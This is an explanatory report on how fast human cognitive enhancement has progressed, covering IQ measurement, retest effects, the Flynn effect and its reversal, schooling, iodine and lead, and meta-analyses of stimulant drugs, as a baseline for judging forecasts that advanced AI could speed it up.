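# How fast human cognitive enhancement has progressed, and how advanced AI could change its pace

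## What cognitive enhancement is and how its rate is measured

Cognitive enhancement means deliberately raising the mental ability of people who are not ill. People have tried to do this with caffeine and stimulant drugs, with memory and reasoning exercises, with electric currents through the skull and electrodes inside it, and more recently by selecting embryos for their genes. The practice began before scientists studied it. *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, a 2026 study of public attitudes, mentions the stimulants people took as "study drugs" in the 1930s and, long before that, the chewing of coca leaves to stay alert.

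Some people expect advanced AI to compress decades of progress in cognitive enhancement into years or even months. Advanced AI here means AI that can do most of a researcher's mental work, including planning and directing experiments. Judging this prediction requires knowing how fast the field moved before. That is hard to establish, because "how fast" has two different answers and much of what looks like a gain in intelligence is something else.

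### Enhancement, treatment, skill and tool

Definitions of cognitive enhancement vary widely. Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, use one of the broadest definitions, which covers anything that amplifies or extends the mind's core capacities by improving information processing inside or outside the head. This includes schooling, e-mail and academic peer review. The neuroscientist Martha Farah defines it much more narrowly as "the use of medications or other brain treatments for improving normal healthy cognition", as quoted in *Cognitive Enhancement*, a paper on the field's open psychological questions.

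A workable definition for measuring progress falls between the two. It includes training as well as brain treatments, but excludes anything that only restores lost ability, teaches a single skill or gives the person a better tool.

Treatment is the hardest of these to separate from enhancement. In 2003 the US President's Council on Bioethics described therapy as trying to return people with known diseases or impairments to a normal state, and enhancement as trying to improve on the normal workings of body and mind. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* treats that contrast as the most useful rule of thumb, and Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, use the phrase "better than well" for the same idea. The rule doesn't settle every case. A cochlear implant is a therapy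 if deafness is a deficit, but *Qualitative assessment of patients’ attitudes and expectations toward BCIs* points out that it becomes an enhancement for anyone who denies that deafness is one. Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu (2014), in *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, think any such distinction contains a value judgement, so they count every improvement over a person's earlier level as enhancement.

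The fuzzy definition of enhancement may not matter much to lawmakers. RAND, a research organisation, studied brain-computer interfaces (devices that read brain activity into a computer, stimulate the brain, or do both) and concluded that the problems of governing them depend mainly on how and where people use them, whatever the label. The definition matters a great deal for measuring progress, as research on the narcolepsy drug modafinil shows. One review that Maslen and colleagues summarise found clear evidence that a single dose improves memory and executive function (roughly, planning and self-control) in sleep-deprived people. In rested adults, it found some gains on particular tasks, many null results and an occasional impairment. The sleep-deprived volunteers were not ill, but the drug restored part of what they had lost, so counting that result as enhancement would overstate the field's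 progress.

Bostrom and Roache report that memory tricks can improve performance on a specific memorisation task by 1,000% or more, while drugs typically give 10 to 20% on some laboratory task. They still take the drugs seriously because they think a drug's effect is usually broad. A drug might improve everything that relies on working memory (the ability to hold and handle information over a few seconds), while a memory trick helps only with the kind of list the person has practised. They are right to consider breadth as well as size, but their claim that drugs usually have broad effects is less certain. Five years later, Maslen and colleagues found that the drugs' effects, when detected, were often limited to specific tasks and certain doses, and did not appear in everyone.

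Forecasts of smarter humans concern unaided ability, meaning what a person can do without a computer or an AI system at hand, so tools don't count as enhancement here. A broader definition is also reasonable. Some philosophers hold that the mind extends into notebooks and phones, a view that Gordon and Seth find useful for thinking about implants, and Bostrom and Roache say outright that the most dramatic advances in effective cognition have come from outside biology. If tools count, enhancement has been rapid for decades and a person with a chatbot is already far along. Under the narrower definition, an implant that looks up facts for its wearer is a tool like a phone, while one that stimulates brain tissue so that the wearer's own memory stores more could count as enhancement.

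### What an intelligence test measures

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different. John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found the same pattern throughout, with a general component that accounted for around 40% of the differences in people's performance. Psychologists call this component the general factor, or *g*. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes a hierarchy with *g* at the top, domains such as memory, reasoning and speed in the middle, and individual tests at the bottom. A person's score on any one test reflects general ability, ability in that test's domain, the specific skill the test needs, and luck on the day.

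Two different batteries of tests give nearly the same *g*, so it does not depend on one publisher's choice of questions. Nobody knows why the tests correlate, and one old rival theory explains the correlations without a general factor. Anyone who wants to raise *g* therefore has no known mechanism to target and can only try interventions and see whether scores change.

An IQ expresses a person's total test score as a position within a population. The scale has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115 and about 2% score above 130. An IQ of 120 is one and a third standard deviations above the mean; it does not mean 20% more intelligence than an IQ of 100. People's positions are fairly stable over their lives. Deary and colleagues report a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 between scores at age 11 and scores at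 about 80, before correction for measurement error. They also report that people who score one standard deviation higher in youth have a 20 to 25% lower risk of illness and death over the following decades. It is unknown whether gaining 15 points from a pill would bring the same advantage, since those people got their scores without enhancement.

Researchers report the result of an intervention as an effect size, the difference between the treated and untreated groups in standard deviations. On an IQ test the conversion is multiplication by 15:

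gain in IQ points = 15 × effect size

An effect size of 0.1 is 1.5 IQ points and 0.2 is 3 points, but this conversion is safe only when the outcome is a full IQ score. For example, an IQ test might add up ten subtests, with a correlation of one third between each pair (this makes the general component 40% of the variance, Carroll's figure). If a technique raises one subtest by half a standard deviation and leaves the other nine unchanged, the total score rises by 0.08 standard deviations, or 1.2 points, all from that one subtest. Multiplying 0.5 by 15 would wrongly give 7.5 points, because the standard deviation of the total score is about 6.3 times that of a single subtest.

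Percentages are even less informative. A 10% improvement on a word list could be a large or a tiny effect, depending on how widely people's scores vary, and nobody can convert it into points of any kind without knowing that spread.

### Practice, transfer and persistence

People who sit a test twice do better the second time. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) collects meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) and gives average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations (about 6 IQ points) when the second test is identical and 0.22 to 0.23 (a little over 3 points) when it is an alternate version. Coaching gives 0.33 to 0.64 standard deviations, or 5 to nearly 10 points. Some individual studies find much larger gains. In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Pallentin, Rummel and Danner, 2026), 203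 people gained about 10.45 points at each new sitting across three sessions, with the largest gains in memory and the smallest in creativity. The pooled figures are a safer guide to what an ordinary trial should expect, but even by those figures, a before-and-after study that reuses the same test without a control group can show a gain of about 6 points when the treatment has no effect.

*Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists three possible causes of gains on retesting: ability itself may have grown, irrelevant influences on the score may have shrunk, or the person may have learned skills specific to the test. The evidence favours the third. Sommer and Arendasy attribute the gains to strategy refinement. When people find items fairly easy, they have mental capacity left over to notice which approach works on which sort of puzzle, and over many items they get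 better at choosing an approach. This explains why gains are larger on identical tests and predicts that the gains should not spread to general ability. Studies of retesting and coaching support this prediction.

A gain on a test counts as a gain in intelligence only if it transfers, meaning that the person also improves on tasks they have not practised. Otherwise it is a gain in skill, even if the score comes from a good IQ test. A trial of a training programme therefore has to measure its volunteers on unpractised tests, and it needs a comparison group that sits the same tests on the same dates. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* notes that control groups in training studies often do nothing but sit the tests. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) pooled 122 studies with 153,185 people and found no further gain after the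 third sitting, so three sittings before the treatment starts would use up most of the practice effect.

Persistence is how long a gain lasts once the intervention stops, or once the body gets used to it. Bostrom and Roache warn that some stimulants may lose their effect with long use, and that people who use them to stay awake miss the sleep in which the brain consolidates memories. A temporary gain still counts, but for less than a lasting gain of the same size. For example, a drug that adds 3 points for half of the waking day, taken every other day, adds 0.75 points on average.

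A gain is verified if researchers have shown it in a controlled study, using tests the participants had not practised and enough participants to distinguish it from chance, and other researchers have replicated it. Most announced gains fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Two rates

The first rate is how quickly the frontier grows, where the frontier is the largest verified cognitive gain available to a healthy adult in a given year. Forecasts of superhumanly clever people are usually about the frontier.

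The second measure is the change in a population's mean ability, which is roughly the share of people who use a technique times its lasting effect. If 10% of people use a technique that gives them a lasting gain of 3 points, the mean rises by 0.3 points. This estimate is rough because it assumes that users gain as much as the volunteers in the trial did.

The share of people who use enhancers is hard to estimate. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* cites studies in which 2% to 45.6% of healthy people used them, depending on the sample. Assuming a generous 3 lasting points per user, the average would rise by 0.06 points at the low figure and about 1.4 at the high one. The real rise would be smaller in both cases, since many of those people presumably took a stimulant for an exam and then stopped.

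The frontier and the population mean can move independently. If a new drug gave a verified gain of 20 points and one person in ten thousand took it, the frontier would advance sharply, but the population mean would rise by only 0.002 points. An intervention worth a single point, applied to every child in a country, would raise the mean by one point and leave the frontier where it was. Embryo selection does nothing for a healthy adult, so it cannot move the adult frontier until the selected children grow up.

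A small change in the mean is hard to detect because the mean drifts anyway. Scores rose from generation to generation through the middle of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect, which in the United States has run at roughly 3 points a decade. Test publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they update a test, which hides the drift, so researchers have to give the same people an old test and a new one to measure it. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* does this with the newest version of the main adult IQ test, in samples of 186 and 98 people, and reports a rise of 1.2 points, compared with the 3 expected at the usual rate. The 0.3-point rise in the example above equals one year of drift at the old rate, so someone watching national averages would not notice it.

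### Baseline, compression factor and the three trajectories

The baseline rate is the pace at which verified gains grew before advanced AI. The compression factor compares a later period with it:

compression factor = years of progress at the baseline rate ÷ years actually taken

Twenty years of progress in six months is a factor of 40. Fifty years in five, or a hundred in ten, is a factor of 10, which is the range that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has forecast for biology. (The ends of that range have to be paired with care: a hundred years in five would be 20, and fifty in ten only 5.)

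We consider three trajectories. On the slow one, verified gains continue near the baseline rate. On the accelerated one, they come about ten times faster for 5 to 10 years. On the sudden one, decades of baseline progress arrive within about a year. The resulting gains in IQ points depend on the baseline, so the table shows them for baselines of 0.03 points a year (3 points in a century) and 0.3 points a year. The second figure is the old pace of the Flynn effect, used here only to illustrate a faster rate.

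| Trajectory | Compression factor | Gain if the baseline is 0.03 points a year | Gain if the baseline is 0.3 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, over ten years | about 1 | 0.3 points | 3 points |
| Accelerated, over ten years | about 10 | 3 points | 30 points |
| Sudden, twenty years of progress in six months | 40 | 0.6 points | 6 points |

With the small baseline, the sudden trajectory produces a gain of 0.6 points. This would meet the definition and count as sudden, but nobody would notice it.

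The main difficulty with measuring rates in this field is that when verified past gains are close to zero, small errors in that baseline greatly change any comparison with it. Suppose the best verified gain from ninety years of work, starting with the study drugs of the 1930s, is 1 point, with an error of up to 1 point either way. If a new technique then added 10 points in five years, the compression factor (how many times faster this is than the old rate) would be 90 if the true baseline were 2 points, 180 if it were 1 point, and undefined if it were 0. The baseline can also change later, since one failed replication of an old result is enough to shrink it and make all progress since then look faster.

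The ratio can just as easily make a trivial result look impressive. On the same baseline of 1 point in ninety years, a new pill that adds one verified point within a year has a compression factor of 90, more than double that of the sudden trajectory in the table. Yet one point is less than a third of what people gain by retaking the test in an alternate version.

A compression factor therefore means little without the gain in points, how long the gain lasts and how many people have it. The ratio is more reliable when the baseline is well above zero. Of the rates above, only the Flynn effect clearly meets that condition, and no one planned it. Deary and colleagues still describe its causes as mysterious.

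## Gains from schooling, nutrition and less lead: the comparison case

Average intelligence test scores climbed for most of the twentieth century, while people stayed at school longer, ate better and caught fewer diseases. This is the largest rise in measured intelligence on record, and it involved no drug, implant or training programme. Its size is a useful comparison for what brain technologies have achieved since, although a good part of it may not be a rise in intelligence.

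### The twentieth-century rise

In 1932 and again in 1947, researchers gave the same test to almost every 11-year-old in Scotland, 87,498 children the first time and 70,805 the second. The organisers feared that less intelligent parents were having more children and pulling the average down. *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence* reports that the average had instead risen substantially. In 1984 the psychologist James Flynn found that American scores had also risen. Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber* gives his figure as 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 3 points a decade.

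Two large meta-analyses, one by the psychologists Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek, support that rate. They found an average gain of about 3 points a decade over the past century, according to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts. Gains sped up and slowed down over that period, and in recent years scores have fallen in some places.

Researchers can measure the rise in IQ scores by comparing people's scores on an old and a new test, or by giving one test to successive generations. The first method can mislead if the new version differs in content as well as norms, and the second if later volunteers come from a different part of society. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, used both methods on 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, whom researchers had tested repeatedly between the ages of 7 and 15 from 1957 to 1999.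 Children born a decade later scored 3.05 points higher on full-scale IQ. When a new version of the test was introduced, scores at a given age dropped, usually by 3 to 7 points, as expected if the public's performance had risen since the old norms were set. The sample was about 90% white and came from one city, but its rate of gain was almost exactly Flynn's.

A population's genes barely change in a few decades, so they cannot explain a change this fast. Something in the environment must have caused most of it.

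### The reversal

Scores in Norway stopped rising with the men born around 1975 and then fell. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg worked out whether families or circumstances were responsible. Norwegian men take an ability test when they report for military service, so they had scores for the vast majority of men born between 1962 and 1991, which they matched to official records that identify brothers.

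Scores rose and then fell even among full brothers, who get their genes from the same two parents, so a younger brother does not inherit worse genes because he was born later. According to Reason, scores within families rose by 0.20 points a year for men born from 1962 to 1975, then fell by 0.33 points a year for those born up to 1991. Between families, the figures were 0.18 and 0.34. If scores had fallen only because less able parents were having more children, or because the mix of families had changed, the national average would have dropped but brothers would have shown no trend.

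Published figures for the size of the fall differ, probably because of missing data. The raw average fell 2.6 points, from 102.3 for men born in 1975 to 99.7 for those born in 1991, while the World Economic Forum's *IQs are falling* (2018) gives a drop of five. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg, 2019) explains that more men had no score towards the end of the period, and that these men tended to have low-scoring brothers. The raw average therefore overstated the average for the later years. A fall of 0.33 points a year over sixteen years comes to 5.3 points, which fits the larger figure.

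In a simpler analysis, Bratsberg and Rogeberg found the same rise, turning point and decline among brothers, but the decline was much smaller than the one between families. The two sets of trends matched closely only after corrections for missing scores, for changes in how parents treat later-born sons, and for the tendency of a very high scorer's brother to score closer to the average. So the evidence that genes played no part is a bit weaker than the strong evidence that the environment pushed scores down. Low-scoring men did not have more children than others, which supports the claim that genes played no part.

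Scores have also fallen outside Norway. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a synthesis that found reversals in 13 countries across four continents. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a 2026 review, describes gains in Finland from 1988 to 1997 followed by losses, and gains in Denmark that stalled in the 1990s and turned into a decline in the early 2000s. Gains lasted longer in the United States. Reason cites a 2018 review, co-written by Flynn, in which American scores kept rising at the historic rate from 1989 to 2014. The newest adult test suggests a slower rise since then, as the previous section noted.

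Nobody has established what caused the declines. Bratsberg and Rogeberg list changes in schooling, media use, nutrition and health as candidates, along with social effects of immigration on everyone's environment, but their data cannot distinguish among them.

### Intelligence or test skill?

The average American of 1932 would score 86 on the norms of 1978, below more than four fifths of the population. It is hard to believe that people who ran the same sort of farms, firms and households were that much less intelligent, so many researchers suspect that people learned to do better on tests without becoming much cleverer. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* similarly warns that younger people are not smarter in practice just because they outperform older ones on the same measures.

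The usual way to check whether *g*, the general factor, has risen is to compare gains across subtests. If it had, scores should have risen most on the subtests that depend on it most. In the Louisville data, this did not happen consistently. Scores on coding, a speed task in which children match symbols to numbers, rose by the equivalent of 5.2 IQ points a decade. Vocabulary scores did not change significantly by either method. Giangrande and colleagues found that eight of the eleven subtests departed from the pattern that a pure rise in *g* would produce. The puzzle-like subtests gained more than a rise in *g* would explain, and the verbal ones gained less.

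Those departures were small to moderate, and a model that attributes the whole rise to *g* still estimated it at 3.10 points a decade. This estimate calls for some caution because the model fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.62 on a fit index where researchers usually look for 0.95.

The Norwegian evidence counts more strongly against the view that intelligence rose. Since 1954 the armed forces have used an unchanged test of figure puzzles, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, analysed the three parts separately and found that the rise up to 1993 came mainly from the figure puzzles, while the later decline came mainly from the word and mathematics parts. They could not attribute either the rise or the decline to general ability.

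If they are right, much of Norway's decline in test scores isn't a decline in intelligence either. An unchanged test doesn't stay equally hard. Words that were common in 1954 have gone out of use, and young men who have always had a calculator get little practice at arithmetic. The Nordic review reports both explanations. It would be inconsistent to accept these explanations for the fall but treat every point of the earlier rise as real, since figure puzzles may have become more familiar over the same decades.

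A good counterargument is that *g* may be the wrong yardstick. Giangrande and colleagues argue that *g* is a statistical summary of how test scores correlate, and that a person's abilities can improve without *g* improving. They note that the effects of iodine deficiency and brain injury don't follow the pattern of *g* either, yet people still regard those deficits as real. They favour the explanation that gains are uneven because modern society rewards people who specialise, developing some abilities much further than others.

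If people are specialising, the correlations between different abilities should weaken over time, but studies disagree on whether they have. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns* (2024) reports weakening correlations and treats them as one driver of the recent declines. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, a 2025 study of Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, found no meaningful change. Its gains between 1992 and 2007 ranged from 0.39 points a year on one subtest to 2.37 on verbal arithmetic. The higher figure equals about 24 points a decade, which more plausibly reflects the sample of fewer than 175 highly selected people than a gain across the Austrian population.

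The gains appeared on most subtests, but they were too uneven to come entirely from a rise in general ability. Three points a decade is therefore best read as an upper limit on how fast general intelligence rose.

### What a year of school adds

Schooling is the best-measured single cause of higher scores. People with more education score higher, but clever people also choose to stay longer, so researchers look for cases where something other than ability decided how much schooling a child got. The psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled such studies in a meta-analysis of 142 estimates from 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*. They found that each extra year of education added roughly 1 to 5 points.

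The range is wide because the studies ask different things. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* breaks the average down:

- Starting school a year earlier adds 5.23 points. Here researchers use the birthday cut-off: two children born a few weeks apart can differ by a full year of schooling although they are almost the same age.
- An extra year of basic education adds 2.06 points.
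- An extra year of higher education adds 1.20 points.

The last of these is the least certain. University entry doesn't depend on a birthday cutoff, so researchers compare people who had similar test scores beforehand. But a single earlier score is a noisy measure of ability. Among people with equal scores, those who go on to university were probably slightly more able than their scores indicated, and this difference can be mistaken for an effect of education. The same paper finds that the estimated effect shrinks when a model accounts for this noise.

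A Norwegian reform gives a larger estimate for basic schooling. Between 1955 and 1972 the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and districts made the change at different times for reasons essentially unrelated to their pupils. Researchers could therefore compare how otherwise similar boys scored on the military test at age 19. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year in a sample of more than 100,000 men. A boy whom the reform kept in school for both years gained about 7 points and still had them some years after he left. Estimates from individual studies range from 1 point to 10.8, according to *Students’ intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*.

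*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests several ways school may raise test scores. School teaches facts and procedures, which directly raise scores on knowledge-based tests. It also teaches strategies and test-taking skills. Finally, it demands more memory and reasoning than most jobs do, which may help those abilities grow during childhood. Only this last route is clearly a gain in intelligence as opposed to skill. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) provides some evidence for it, applying the birthday cut-off to 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. Schooling raised working memory and abstract reasoning as well as acquired knowledge, and two years of it made more difference than the children's family circumstances or measured genetic advantages had made since birth.

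### Iodine and lead

The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones for the developing brain, and children whose mothers get too little can suffer permanent damage. Parts of the United States have little iodine in their soil and water. Manufacturers began adding it to table salt in 1924, and most of the country was soon eating it. Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, used military records to compare people born before and after the change in places naturally poor and naturally rich in iodine. The iodine-poor places caught up, as expected if the salt mattered. The economists estimate a gain of about one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points, for the most deficient quarter of the population. The average gain across the whole population was almost 4 points, equal to a little more than a decade of the Flynn effect. Nobody randomised the salt,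 so the estimate rests on comparing places and birth years, but the comparison is close to an experiment because the change was sudden and nationwide and some places needed the iodine more than others.

Lead, by contrast, is toxic to the developing brain, and researchers have found no safe dose. Before 1979 there was no convincing evidence that modest exposure lowered IQ. Later studies found lower scores even in children whose lead levels were well below the official level of concern. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* describes a study of more than 4,000 children in which reading scores fell more per unit of lead at low doses than at high ones.

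The sociologist Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that leaded petrol reduced the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, a figure quoted in the 2026 paper *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*. That is about 2.6 points each for a population of roughly 320 million. More than 170 million of those people had childhood lead levels above the concern threshold of their time. McFarland's team calculated the total from exposure and an assumed loss per unit of lead rather than by comparing test scores, so its accuracy depends on that assumption.

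Cleaner air could have contributed only to the later part of the Flynn effect in the United States. Airborne lead there peaked between 1960 and 1974, in the middle of the long rise in scores, so scores climbed despite lead for much of the century.

### Why these gains run out

Removing a deficit, like any other technique, raises the average by the share of people affected times the points each of them gains. For iodine this is 0.25 × 15, or 3.75 points. Once every child gets enough iodine, the share is zero and more iodine adds nothing. The United States has nearly reached that point with lead. *Animal Models of Childhood Exposure to Lead or Manganese* cites a review in which about 2.6% of American preschool children had 5 micrograms or more per decilitre of blood. If each of them loses 5 points (a figure chosen for illustration), ending the remaining exposure would raise the average by 0.13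 points. The true figure is probably higher, since smaller doses also do harm, but much less is left to recover than in 1970.

Schooling fits this pattern less neatly. Judd and colleagues found that it helped children about equally whatever their genetic scores, so it doesn't only help the disadvantaged. But the benefit per year shrinks from 5 points at the start to 1 or less at university, and each extra year takes a year of the student's time. A country that keeps everyone in school until 16 or 18 has already made the larger gains.

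In Denmark, test scores rose from the 1950s to the 1980s, most of all among the lowest scorers, and then stopped rising. This looks like the result of correcting a deficit until little of it was left. That would explain a plateau, but scores in several countries have fallen. Either something new is harming cognitive ability or the tests have become outdated, and an analysis by Nordmo and colleagues makes outdated tests the more likely explanation in Norway.

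None of these changes improves cognition in healthy adults who are already well fed, well schooled and free of lead. Adding iodine and removing lead also count as preventing harm under the definition used here, so the old rate of 3 points a decade can be compared with the rate of enhancement but cannot serve as its baseline.

| Change | Points | Years taken | Points per decade | Can it be compared? |
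|---|---|---|---|---|
| American scores, 1932–1978 | +14 | 46 | +3.0 | Yes, as a change in the mean; partly test skill |
| Louisville children, 1957–1999 | about +13 | 42 | +3.05 | Yes, with the same doubt |
| Norwegian men born 1962–1975 | +2.6 | 13 | +2.0 | Yes, as a change in the mean; mostly figure puzzles |
| Norwegian men born 1975–1991 | −5.3 | 16 | −3.3 | Yes, as a change in the mean; the test may have aged |
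| One extra year of basic school | +2.1 (3.7 in Norway's reform) | 1 per pupil | None | No: a pupil cannot repeat it for ten years |
| Iodised salt in the United States | +15 for the neediest quarter, almost +4 on average | Children born after 1924 | None | No: it happens once |
| Leaded petrol in the United States | −2.6 on average | Several decades | None | No: a calculated loss among people alive in 2015 |

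## Drugs: how they act on the healthy brain and how little they have added

Iodine and extra schooling raised scores by supplying something children lacked. Improving the cognition of well-fed, well-schooled adults with drugs is harder, because their brains already work normally. People have been trying drugs for about ninety years, so drugs provide one of the longest records of how fast deliberate enhancement progresses.

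Few new enhancement drugs have appeared since the 1930s, when amphetamine reached pharmacies and students began using it to study. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) went on sale in 1954, according to Scientific American's *A Safe Drug to Boost Brainpower*, and doctors began prescribing it for hyperactivity in the 1960s. Chemists at the Belgian company UCB made piracetam, the first racetam, in 1964. American regulators approved donepezil (Aricept) for Alzheimer's disease in 1996 and modafinil for narcolepsy in 1998. The newest of these five drugs is 28 years old, and together they make up only three or four classes, since methylphenidate acts much as amphetamine does and modafinil overlaps with both.

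### From the pill to the test score

Nerve cells signal to each other by releasing chemicals called neurotransmitters into the narrow gap between them. The two that matter most for stimulants are dopamine, which is important for motivation, and norepinephrine, which is important for alertness. Both are called catecholamines. A signal ends when transporter proteins pump the chemical back into the cell that released it.

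Methylphenidate blocks the dopamine pump and, more weakly, the norepinephrine pump, so both chemicals stay in the gap between neurons longer. Amphetamine does this too and also makes cells release extra dopamine, as Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) explain in *Not so smart?*. Modafinil's mechanism is less clear. It weakly blocks the dopamine pump and affects norepinephrine, but it also raises glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, in some regions and lowers GABA, the main inhibitory one, in others. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* adds that modafinil seems to activate the hypocretin system, which keeps people awake. Donepezil blocks the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine, a transmitter involved in memory.

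At low doses, methylphenidate raises catecholamines mainly in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that helps people keep a goal in mind and ignore distractions. People feel more awake, and dull work bothers them less. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* describes research in which methylphenidate increased students' interest in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises. Someone who stays alert and interested has fewer lapses in a long, boring test and so scores higher.

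Memory may improve by another route. A 2015 review, *The impact of neuroscience on society*, reports that amphetamine and methylphenidate help learning mainly when people have to recall or recognise material after a delay, which suggests that the drugs affect how the brain stores it. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, say that nobody knows exactly how any of the three main drugs (modafinil, methylphenidate and dexamphetamine, the more active form of amphetamine) enhances cognition.

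### Why a bigger dose does not help

Performance rises with catecholamine levels up to a peak and then falls, in an upside-down U. People are drowsy and distractible when levels are too low, and jittery and less orderly in their thinking when levels are too high. The usual explanation is that the prefrontal cortex has several kinds of receptor for the same chemical. Modest amounts act mostly on receptors that strengthen whatever the person is holding in mind, while larger amounts also act on receptors that weaken it.

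A made-up example shows how the curve affects a drug trial. Suppose the best catecholamine level is 100, and a person's score falls by the square of their distance from that level. A dose raises everyone's level by 20.

- Someone at 70 loses 900 points for being 30 short. The dose moves them to 90, where they lose only 100, so they gain 800.
- Someone at 90 overshoots to 110 and scores exactly as before.
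- Someone already at 100 moves to 120 and loses 400.

The average gain is 133, a sixth of what the first person got. With a curve of this shape, a dose helps only people whose shortfall is more than half the dose, and those who started lowest gain the most.

Trials show some of this pattern. *The effect of fampridine on working memory* reports a trial of a multiple sclerosis drug in 43 healthy young adults who took it for three and a half days. On average it did not improve working memory, but people with lower starting scores did better on the drug than on placebo (a correlation of −0.37 between starting score and benefit). In *Methylphenidate enhances or impairs the cognitive control of Pavlovian bias*, Geurts, den Ouden and colleagues (2026) studied people's tendency to act when they expect a reward and hold back when they expect a punishment. Whether methylphenidate improved or impaired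 control of this tendency depended on a person's working-memory capacity. Modafinil's benefit to sleep-deprived people also fits the pattern.

Two measurement problems could also explain why low scorers gain most. People who already do well on an easy test have no room to improve, and Bowman and colleagues suggest this is one reason stimulants seem to help patients more than healthy people. Low scores are also partly bad luck, so low scorers tend to do better on the next test even without a drug. A placebo comparison guards against this second problem only if researchers measure the starting score in a separate session.

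### What the pooled trials found

Roberts and colleagues pooled 47 studies that gave healthy, rested adults a single dose of modafinil, methylphenidate or dexamphetamine and compared them with people on placebo, or with the same people on another day. The table also converts the results to IQ points, but only roughly, because none of the studies measured a full IQ score.

| Drug | Studies | Effect size (95% interval) | Rough IQ points (95% interval) |
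|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | 1.8 (0.3 to 3.2) |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | 3.2 (1.4 to 4.8) |
| Dexamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | 3.2 (−0.9 to 7.1) |

The data in Roberts and colleagues' analysis are too weak to support their conclusion that dexamphetamine produces no improvement and that researchers can probably drop it as a candidate. Dexamphetamine's central estimate equals methylphenidate's, and its interval is wider because there were fewer studies and their results disagreed more. Their own test did not show that the effect was too small to matter. Modafinil came closer to being shown negligible, because its overall effect fell inside the range they had set in advance as too small to matter.

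The gains varied by ability. Methylphenidate improved recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42) and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a wrong response (0.27). It had no detectable effect on switching between tasks, updating working memory or selective attention. Modafinil reliably improved only the updating of working memory (0.28). These figures are much bigger than the overall ones, but each covers a narrow ability. On the ten-subtest IQ test in the earlier example, a gain of 0.43 on one subtest adds about 1 point to the total.

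The rough conversion could also be too low. If methylphenidate raised all ten subtests by 0.21 standard deviations, the total would go up by 5 points, because gains on every subtest add up faster than the random differences between subtests. Such a uniform gain seems unlikely, since several abilities did not improve at all and the pooled tests left out vocabulary and abstract reasoning, which count for a lot in a full IQ test. Three points is a fair guess for methylphenidate, and more likely too high than too low.

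The estimate may also be too high for other reasons. Where studies included several doses, difficulty levels or test times, Roberts and colleagues used the highest dose, the hardest level and the time nearest the drug's peak in the blood. They found no publication bias in a statistical check, but they had to leave out 22 published papers that didn't report usable numbers, and many of those papers had found no effect.

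Other pooled analyses found effects of similar size. An earlier one, which Roberts and colleagues summarise, pooled studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine and found effects of about 0.20 on inhibitory control and short-term memory and 0.45 on memory after a delay. *Neurocognitive enhancement or impairment* found a gain of 0.28 in accuracy on tests of processing speed and no change in planning or decision-making.

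Gains this small are easy to miss in a single trial. *Enhancement stimulants* reported that Adderall, a mix of amphetamine salts, had no effect on any of many tests of memory, executive function and creativity in a placebo-controlled study. The study had enough people to detect a medium-sized effect (around 0.5) but not to rule out one of 0.2. Students take these drugs to pass exams, but an effect that is hard to find in a laboratory is unlikely to change many grades. In 2025, *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* reported that 20 milligrams made no difference to exam results in a trial with 75 participants. Users may not notice the lack of benefit, because the drugs may lead people to overrate their own performance, according to a 2010 review cited by Roberts and colleagues.

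Methylphenidate's effect on recall comes closest to a verified gain. The studies had placebo controls, several groups found the effect, and it remained when any one result was removed from the pool. But the analysis covers only single doses, so it doesn't show whether the benefit survives months of use, and it provides no evidence that a benefit outlasts the drug.

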